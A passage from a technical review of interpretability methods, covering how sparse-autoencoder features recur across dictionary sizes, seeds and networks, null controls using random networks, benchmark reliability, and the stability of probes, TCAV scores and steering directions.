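One test of completeness adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. A drop in error means the feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise means the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, while closer matches tended to increase it. By this cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size.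 One of them was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature fired, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

These results show that the smaller SAE was incomplete, but they don't show that its size was the only reason. Another SAE of the same size, trained from a different seed, might also have learned some of the 657 features. Repeating the test with two small SAEs would show how many.

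Some of the features that weren't new resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined features rather than simply split one. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. With three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. If the "blue" and "square" directions were perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" feature would have a cosine of 0.71 with each. Nearest-neighbor matching at 0.7 would then count the combined feature as a recurrence of one of its parts.

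To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It reconstructed the direction for Albert Einstein from features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

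The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of a random direction in 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions share components. But almost half of the variance remained unexplained, so the Einstein feature is not just a sum of these components. The components also resembled features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, which supports the idea that larger dictionaries combine features that smaller ones learn separately.

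Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a definitive list of features and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They examined only two language models, and their largest SAE had 98,304 features, so they can't rule out that much larger dictionaries behave differently. But their results give a reason to expect features to vary more when the dictionary size changes than when only the random seed does, because optimizing for sparsity favors different features at different sizes.

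Comparisons between sizes should also be reported in both directions. In the GPT-2 SAEs trained on web text, 89% of the features in a 3,072-feature dictionary had a match in a 12,288-feature dictionary, but only 26% of the larger dictionary's features had a match in the smaller one. The 26% figure is low largely because the larger dictionary has four times as many features.

### Comparing features across networks

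Decoder directions from different networks can't be compared directly. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M has 768, so the cosine between their directions is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, each network has its own coordinates, as was the case for Li and Ni's three image classifiers.

One alternative is to run both networks on the same text and match features whose activations correlate. Another is to compare the overall arrangement of the features, such as which ones lie close together in each network. A third is to train a joint dictionary, as crosscoders and Universal SAEs do. In its simplest form, one set of feature activations $z$ reconstructs both networks:

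$$\hat h_A=W_A z+b_A,\qquad \hat h_B=W_B z+b_B .$$

Each feature then has a direction in each network, and no matching is needed. But the design assumes that the networks share features, so the shared features are weaker evidence of recurrence than matches between separately trained SAEs.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models, combined the first two approaches. The researchers paired each feature in one network with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually 10–30% of the pairs remained.

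Lan and colleagues then compared the arrangement of the remaining decoder directions in two ways. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds the weighted sums of those axes that correlate best between the networks, and averages the correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of features within each network and checks whether these distances rank similarly in both networks. For the null, they shuffled the feature pairings between the networks.

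Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA gave a score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. SVCCA allows one arrangement to be stretched to fit the other, while RSA compares the distances as they are, so the networks seem to share much of the arrangement but not its exact distances. Most comparisons between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M also had p-values of 0.01 or less, except those involving the first layer.

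These p-values apply only to the pairs that survived the filters. Because those pairs respond to some of the same words, a good score could mean that both networks place related words near each other, which is real agreement but doesn't show that the other features recur. The 10–30% isn't a recurrence rate, since the filters also removed features that might have had good matches. Lan and colleagues measured the correlations on at most 30,000 tokens, too few for features that fire once in 100,000 tokens.

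The main comparisons were also between closely related networks, within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, because matching by token requires a shared tokenizer. Agreement between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 is weak evidence that networks from different developers would agree.

Smaller groups of features need their own baselines. For 24 features related to emotions in the two Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For 228 features related to time, shuffled pairs scored 0.05. Not every group passed the test. In a comparison of Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 features for countries scored 0.39 against a shuffled average of 0.17, with a p-value of 0.07.

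Comparing activation levels between networks requires measurement invariance as well as a good score. Lim and colleagues' stability predictor transfers between Pythia models, but it predicts only which features recur across SAE seeds within each model, so the transfer doesn't show that the models share features.

### Convergence after calibration

Related research compares whole activations across many more networks. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the usual similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated.

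Similarity scores between networks can be high by chance for two reasons. The chance level of many scores rises with the ratio of dimensions to samples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which is more likely to be high by chance when the networks have more layers.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which image goes with which caption. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the highest score again, and repeat this many times. If $c$ is the 95th percentile of the scores, including the original, a raw score $s$ becomes

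$$s_{cal}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20, and anything at or below 0.25 becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. One score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of samples. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A second score counts how many of each sample's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both networks. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the number of dimensions. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. The researchers conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which samples they place close together,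 but not in the distances between those samples.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes two differences, because the neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores exact distances. This score counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the samples. After calibration, the score also generally rose with model capability, so the paper concludes that the agreement extends beyond local neighborhoods.

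The new score is less global than it sounds, because a minimum spanning tree always links each sample to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two networks that match only in each sample's nearest neighbor would therefore share much of the same tree.

You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, giving each link the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

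where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the rescaled distances in the two networks. Smaller values of $\tau$ make the test stricter, and the rise with capability flattened as they reduced it. Some flattening is inevitable. At $\tau=0.01$, a link whose length differs by 10% gets a weight of less than 0.0001, so even two very similar networks would score close to zero. The result rules out nearly exact agreement on distances but leaves room for rough agreement.

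Agreement between whole activations doesn't guarantee that SAE features recur. Two SAEs trained on the same network with different random seeds receive identical activations, so all these similarity scores would be perfect. Yet Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs shared only 42% of their features on Pythia-160M. Researchers should therefore compare any match rate between networks with the rate between seeds on each network.

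## Comparing features from trained networks with features from random ones

All the comparisons between dictionaries so far used trained networks, so they can't show that training produced the features. Testing this requires running the same method on an untrained network.

### The dead salmon as a test

The false positives in the 2009 dead-salmon scan came from testing each small region of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. A correction removes that kind of error, but it isn't enough for neural networks if the baseline is guessing. A probe on a random network can beat guessing by a wide margin, because the activations still contain information about the input.

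*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares the trained network's score $T_{obs}$, such as a probe's accuracy, with the scores $T_b$ of $B$ null networks. In general form, the p-value from the counting method is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{obs}\}}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network were another member of the null family, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores. Without the added 1, a score that beat every null score would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of networks can justify.

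What a small p-value means depends on what the null leaves intact:

| Null | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input texts | Everything the network learned |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the network learned about each word by itself | What the layers learned to compute |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Alignment with neurons and with later layers |
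| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The link between activations and labels |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | What it learned later |

Some of these nulls work only for certain claims. A new SAE trained on rotated activations can learn rotated versions of the same features, with about the same explanation scores as before. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about single neurons, or about a fixed SAE whose directions no longer fit the rotated activations. Checkpoints from one training run can show when a feature appears, but they aren't independent draws, so they can't provide a valid p-value.

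### The cost of testing every feature

With 100 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Reaching the Bonferroni cutoff for 16,384 features would take about 328,000 null networks. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one GPU to train an SAE on 500 million tokens. At that rate, training SAEs for 100 null networks would take 50 days of GPU time, and training them for 328,000 would take about 450 years.

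Features also have no counterparts in another network's dictionary, so feature 5,000, for example, has no null scores of its own. Pooling avoids both problems by comparing each feature with all the features from all the null networks. Twenty null networks with 16,384 features each give 327,680 null scores, which is just enough to reach the Bonferroni cutoff. Pooling is a proposal that no one seems to have validated for SAEs.

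Pooling assumes that the null scores are comparable. Rare and common features may tend to get different scores even on random networks, so it would be safer to compare features that fire about equally often. That leaves fewer null scores for each feature. Features from the same network also aren't independent, so if one of the 20 networks is unusual, all 16,384 of its scores may be unusual too.

The pooled scores can also give a rough estimate of the FDR. Suppose 4,000 features from the trained network have an explanation score above 0.9, and random networks average 1,000 such features. About a quarter of the 4,000 could then be features that a random network would also produce, though the estimate doesn't identify which ones.

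A stricter option uses only the highest score from each null dictionary. With 19 null networks, a feature that beats all 19 scores passes a 5% test that accounts for the number of features. If the trained network were no different from the null networks, its dictionary would contain the best feature at most one time in 20. But explanation scores can't exceed 1, so if any null dictionary contains a feature with a perfect score, no feature can pass.

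### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One random version used the weights from before training. Another replaced each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and a third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained network with fresh noise in place of every word's embedding, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

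They scored explanations of 100 features from each SAE, mainly with fuzzing, in which a language model sees texts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Results were similar with a second test, detection, in which the language model judges only whether a text contains a token that activates the feature. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, so explanation scores can sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones.

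The features differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they kept responding to only one or a few. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to explain, so it can score as well as a feature for a more abstract idea.

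This leads to an objection, which is that a random network keeps real structure from its input. Suppose an input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is sparse. A random layer with weights $W$ turns it into

$$Wx=(WD)z,$$

which is the same sparse code with new directions. Heap and colleagues found that nonlinear random layers can even make data look sparser than it was. An SAE on a random network can therefore find real properties of the text, and a feature in a trained network isn't meaningless because a random network has one like it. The trained network may well use its "Tuesday" feature.

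*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that the relevant measure is the increase over the null. In its probing experiments, much of the information about parts of speech survives random layers, so only the accuracy that trained layers add over random ones is evidence of learned computation. This answers the objection for claims about what training added, but not for claims that the network uses a feature. Testing those requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. The increase is also informative only if the score has room to rise. An explanation score of 0.9 on a random network leaves little room, whereas the spread over tokens can keep growing.

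Trained and random networks differ much more clearly in how often their features recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on a randomly initialized GPT-2. The share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, though explanation scores could still be high. Their deletion experiment had shown that GPT-2's stable features affect its output, and this comparison adds evidence that the stability depends on training.

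The collapse is somewhat surprising, because one might expect features for single words to recur on a random network too. One possible reason is that the SAEs had only 16,384 features for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and with random embeddings there is little to favor one grouping of the rarer words over another. Training settings chosen for a trained network may also work poorly on random activations, leaving each SAE closer to its own starting point. Longer training on the random network would help separate these explanations. A null that kept the trained embeddings would be stricter and might leave more features stable.

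### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B while restricting part of each SAE, rather than the network, to random values. Because the activations still came from a trained network, this tests whether the directions an SAE learns matter, not whether the network learned anything.

The mildest restriction let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above. With 160 active features, a JumpReLU SAE trained this way explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. A BatchTopK SAE trained this way had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training.

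These directions are only partly random, because a cosine limit of 0.8 lets each one turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given target has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees toward the target raises the cosine to 0.67, almost enough to count as a match in most seed studies. The restricted SAE could therefore learn rough versions of particular features.

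Freezing the decoder completely is a better test of random directions, and it worsened results more. Explained variance fell to 58%. Scores also fell on RAVEL, a benchmark of factual edits. In one such edit, the researcher replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72–0.74, compared with 0.57–0.62 for those with frozen decoders. The mildly restricted version did at least as well as full training.

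Sparse probing, which predicts a label from one or a few SAE features, didn't distinguish even the SAE with a frozen decoder from the fully trained one. With 225 active features, both reached 0.70 accuracy using the single best feature. Training still adjusted the frozen version's encoder, so it could change when each feature fired. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a label by chance. This is a reason to distrust single-feature probing as evidence for an SAE's directions, but it doesn't show that trained and random dictionaries are equally good.

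### How reliable the scores are

A small gap between trained and random networks could also come from the scoring procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues compared how much scores vary with the SAE's design and with scoring choices such as the text collection, the sampled examples and the model that writes the explanations. The scoring choices mattered more for all four scores on both networks they studied. In one case, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%.

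Fuzzing, the main score in Heap and colleagues' random-transformer study, was especially sensitive to how explanations were worded. When van der Ben and colleagues rephrased the explanations for Pythia-160M features, fuzzing had a reliability of 0.24, compared with 0.65–0.86 for the other three scores. This makes fuzzing a poor choice for testing individual features against a null. It doesn't overturn Heap and colleagues' result, since they averaged over 100 features per SAE and detection agreed with fuzzing.

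The average detection score for Pythia-160M also ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 depending on the text collection. That range is about as large as the gap Korznikov and colleagues found between trained and restricted SAEs, although the two studies use slightly different scales. Some of the variation may be legitimate, because a feature for program code can't be tested properly on Wikipedia. However, scores for individual features also differed between two broad collections of web text.

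Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audits six evaluations in SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks. Chanin ran each one five times on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed, and calculated how far apart two single-run scores must be to count as different at the 5% level:

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
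|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By these figures, the 0.02 difference in explanation scores that Korznikov and colleagues found is barely above the noise, and a 0.03 difference in their single-feature probing would be within it.

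The last two evaluations in the table have a more serious problem, because they can score an SAE lower as it trains. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much deleting the features linked to gender reduces the bias. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features that matter most for recognizing one class and checks whether the classifiers for other classes still work. When Chanin deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training progressed. When spurious correlation removal deleted many features, its scores also correlated negatively with the true quality of SAEs on artificial data. Chanin recommends against using either evaluation.

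Even repeatable scores may not separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants beyond chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, including single-feature probing on the smaller set of datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a new SAE design beats an old one in a single run, the seed may therefore be the reason.

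### Features that pass a null control

A feature's interpretation can be wrong even when the scores and null controls are good. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests this with SAEs on two Pythia models. It labels each feature with the next token that is most overrepresented where the feature fires, and accepts the label if that token is more than four times as common there as usual. This criterion rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions, scrambled features and features that almost never fired.

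The study then took the 600 most strongly associated features and deleted them one at a time on new text. If a feature is specific to the token $C$, deleting it should harm predictions of $C$ more than other predictions. The score for this is

$$S=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{SE},$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction loss where $C$ comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase elsewhere, and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if $S$ exceeded 1.96 and its deletion made predictions of $C$ worse.

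Of the 405 features with enough data and suitable controls, 45% passed the deletion test. Only 0.5% of control features passed, although they fired about as often and as strongly. Association with a token is therefore informative, but more than half of the labels that passed the null control failed the deletion test.

Some of those failures may occur because the deletion test misses real effects. The study checked the test on directions chosen to affect a particular token. On Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the SAE features passed. If it also missed 10% of the real effects among SAE features, the true share would be about 44%. The test may miss more, since directions chosen for their effect are probably easier to detect than ordinary features. On Pythia-410M, the check often failed, so those results are harder to interpret.

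Redundancy could also hide a component's effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two parts of a network, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Deleting A doesn't change the output because B still copies the input. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces the output perfectly and would easily beat a random-network baseline, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. Switching A on when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that A matters.

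The SAE study also activated features where they are normally inactive, which supported 65% of the labels. At least one of the two interventions supported 70%. Redundancy is one possible reason for the difference. The remaining 30% of labels aren't necessarily wrong.

The null features in this study were also easy to reject, because none came from an SAE trained on a random network. Such an SAE could easily learn a feature that fires on "San", which is followed by "Francisco" far more often than other tokens are. That feature would probably pass the association test even though the network had learned nothing about cities.

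## Tests for probes and concept directions

Researchers who fit a probe still need to test whether the activations encode the labeled property, whether a refitted probe would have the same direction, and whether the network uses that direction. Because a probe starts from a chosen label, they don't have to search a dictionary or match features between runs.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

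A flexible probe can score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict a word's part of speech. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

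They tested linear probes and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks, on an older language model called ELMo:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

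The first two probes are similarly accurate, but the MLP could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Ranking the layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reverses their order. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy, perhaps only because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

Selectivity is still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes. However, a low value doesn't always mean the probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control accuracy also depends on the activations, since a probe can only memorize words that the activations identify. Its own probe, which uses a trained prompt to get the tag from the language model, scored 74% on random tags. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

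A simpler control shuffles the labels among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times for probes that predict geography and reports the percentage by which the real probe's error is lower than that of the shuffled controls. For example, if the real probe is off by 400 kilometers on average and the controls by 1,000, the reduction is 60%.

Shuffled labels are a weak baseline for probes. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes for 164 concepts scored 0.50 with shuffled labels, but a median of 0.65 with the real labels on an untrained network. The median was already 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and hardly changed after that. Accuracy that close to 1 can't show which layer or checkpoint represents a concept best.

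A good control preserves any shortcut the probe might be using. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model answers the same question directly. Their probes predicted which insertions would lead to the correct answer. Insertions from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. For the control probes, they shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved this shortcut. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 and the control probes 0.55, so position explains little of the result.

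### Three probing tasks against random networks

Control tasks test the probe, while random networks test whether training matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments, each of which compares a trained network with 100 randomized ones:

| Property and network | What the null randomizes | Layers that beat the null |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | All weights | None |
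| Parts of speech, BERT | All weights | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | The layers, but not the embeddings | Last layers |

Probes on every BERT layer classified sentiment far better than chance. But the activations of a network with random weights still reveal which words a review uses, so a probe trained on them can also learn that "terrible" predicts a negative review.

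BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, even though the result was not significant. The experiment used 1,000 sentences, which is few for a probe with 768 weights, and BERT's advantage over random networks grew in the later layers. With more sentences, that advantage might become significant. Testing every layer strictly would also require more null networks, since a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires at least 239.

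In the place-name experiment, what counts as a discovery depends on the null. The probe's score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the coordinates that it predicts. A probe on the trained embeddings alone reaches about 0.45, far above guessing. With a null that uses random embeddings, this score would probably count as a discovery about the network, since the network learned those embeddings. The experiment's null keeps the trained embeddings, so only what the layers add counts.

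Even that null may be too easy to beat, because random layers degrade the information in the embeddings, and $R^2$ falls to about 0.38 by the last layer. A trained network whose layers merely preserved the embeddings would keep their $R^2$ of 0.45 and pass the test without computing anything about location. The trained layers must score above 0.45 to show that they build a better representation of space.

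### TCAV and its significance test

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) asks whether a concept influences a prediction, for example whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognizes zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, fit a linear classifier that separates images of stripes from random images, and take its direction $v$ as the concept vector. For each zebra image $x$ they compute the sensitivity

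$$S(x)=\nabla g(h(x))\cdot v,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation and $g$ is the rest of the network, up to the score for "zebra". The sensitivity is positive if a small step toward stripes raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector about 500 times, each time with new random images. They then use a t-test, with a Bonferroni correction, to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

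This test can be far too lenient, because the concept images stay the same in every run. Suppose the "concept" is a set of random photographs. By chance, their average activation differs a little from the overall average, and this difference recurs in all 500 runs. In the simplest case, where the gradient is the same for every zebra, the concept vector is the difference between the two sets' averages, and the sets are equally large, the test would accept about 90% of random concepts. A better test replaces the concept images with many different random sets, repeats the whole procedure for each, and compares the real concept's average score with theirs.

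The TCAV score can also be unstable even when the vector is stable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that under mild conditions the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their theorem treats the concept examples as fixed, so it doesn't cover the error from having only 50 pictures of stripes. They also show that the variance of the score may not shrink at all as $N$ grows. If a concept has almost no influence, its sensitivities are close to zero, and tiny changes in the vector flip their signs.

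*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of positive sensitivities with an average of $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises. With $\alpha=1$, sensitivities of 0.05 and −0.05 contribute 0.52 and 0.48 instead of 1 and 0. The paper also recommends fitting one vector to all the examples instead of dividing them among many runs.

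### Stable accuracy without a stable direction

Two probes can make nearly the same predictions and point in very different directions. Suppose two neurons each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. One probe has weights (0, 1), so it reads only the second neuron. Another has weights (2, −1). The cosine between these weight vectors is −0.45, yet the probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.96. In general, if $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the outputs of probes $w$ and $v$ is

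$$\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma v}}.$$

If two probes have a low cosine similarity but highly correlated outputs on a dataset, they are interchangeable on that data. They are not necessarily interchangeable for steering, because adding (0, 1) to an activation is a different intervention from adding (2, −1).

The problem is worse when the data are separable, as they almost always are when there are fewer examples than dimensions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite best solution. The weights keep growing, and their direction can depend on the optimizer. A penalty makes the solution unique for a given dataset, but another dataset can still give a quite different solution.

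Probe weights can also point away from the property even with unlimited data. Suppose one neuron contains the signal plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), but the two classes differ only along (1, 0). Mehrafarin and Konstas found a large gap between these two directions in language models. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix gives its activation pattern, which describes how the activations vary with the probe's output. The median cosine between this pattern and the difference between the class averages was 0.99. Between the pattern and the weights, it was only 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

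For this reason, many researchers use the difference between the class averages as a steering direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does so on the grounds that this direction has more causal influence on the output than logistic-regression weights. But it can be worse for reading a property. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), logistic regression and a support vector machine found nearly the same directions, while the difference of averages separated the classes much less well, with an AUROC of at most 0.77 for an animal's sex.

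### How much refitted directions change

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) fits ten logistic-regression probes for toxicity, each on a different set of 500 comments. The average cosine between their weights is 0.25. This is well above chance, since random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.03 of zero, but it is too low to call any one probe's direction the toxicity direction. The paper attributes some of the variation to local minima, which can't be right, because logistic regression has none. If the probes share one underlying direction and their errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that the averages of two sets of ten such probes would have a cosine of about 0.77.

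Differences of averages seem to stabilize with fewer examples than probe weights do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recomputes steering vectors from random subsets and compares them with a vector computed from 500 pairs of examples. For most datasets, 100 pairs gave a cosine above 0.9. This figure overstates stability if the subsets came from the same 500 pairs. In that case, a cosine of 0.90 with the 500-pair vector corresponds to about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs. That is still much higher than 0.25, though the two studies used different data. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared both kinds of direction on the same data and also found the probe weights less stable. Among the five versions of each probe, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82–0.84, even though any two versions shared three quarters of their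 training questions.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee even this much agreement. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) fits probes to a puzzle-solving network with five seeds. On mazes, only four directions were stable, including those for walls and the optimal path, with cosines from 0.47 to 0.79. Several other probes were 78–85% accurate but had unstable directions.

Changing the context can change the direction more than resampling does. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) fits probes that separate true from false statements, with and without an instruction to judge correctness. For simple factual tasks, the two directions were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Probes also lost accuracy when applied to the other kind of prompt. If their weights had been interchangeable, they would have kept working, so the instruction seems to change either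 how the model represents truth or which cues the probe picks up. Capability may also matter, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general one agree more closely in more capable models.

A researcher comparing probes across networks trained from different seeds has to compare their outputs or accuracy instead of their directions. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides copies of BERT trained from different seeds and shows why one network isn't enough, though it uses a measure of gender bias, not a probe. The networks' average bias scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, but it would have been 0.05 if the training seed had made no difference. The paper's multi-bootstrap resamples both the seeds and the test examples, so its uncertainty estimate accounts for variation in both.

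Related examples, such as tokens from the same document, have to be resampled together. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which studies concepts in mathematics, uses a cluster bootstrap for this reason.

When a concept has several directions, the bootstrap should compare subspaces by their principal angles, as for groups of SAE features. A simple score is the average squared cosine of these angles, which is 1 for identical subspaces and about $r/d$ for random $r$-dimensional ones in $d$ dimensions. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use principal angles between bootstrap resamples to check directions that make Llama 3 8B favor Hindi or Spanish over English. They steer in a range of layers where the directions are strong and stable. However, they compute the directions from the features of one autoencoder per layer, so resampling the prompts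 doesn't show whether a retrained autoencoder would give the same directions.

### Removing or adding the direction

A researcher can test whether the network uses a direction $v$ of length 1 by removing it from the activation $h$, which gives $h-(v\cdot h)v$, or adding a multiple of it, which gives $h+\alpha v$, and measuring how the output changes. Removal can miss a real effect if the information is redundant, as with the two correlated neurons.

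The usual control is a random direction. When a test adds a direction to the activations, the random direction should have the same length as the real one. When a test removes a direction, a fair control should match the amount of variance removed, at least roughly, and not just the length. A random direction typically carries only a small share of the activations' variance, so removing it changes them much less than removing a direction that carries a lot.

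*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested steering vectors for seven behaviors, such as flattering the user, on four language models against three increasingly strict controls. The first was a random direction of the same length. The second was computed from the same examples in the same way, but with the two answers in each pair swapped at random. The third was a random direction scaled until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on new questions, while all three controls had average effects near zero. Raj chose the layer and strength for the steering vectors only, so an even stricter control would repeat that choice for each shuffled direction.

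Not all of the effects carried over from multiple-choice questions to free text. Steering toward or away from flattery still worked as intended, but steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both increased hallucination slightly.

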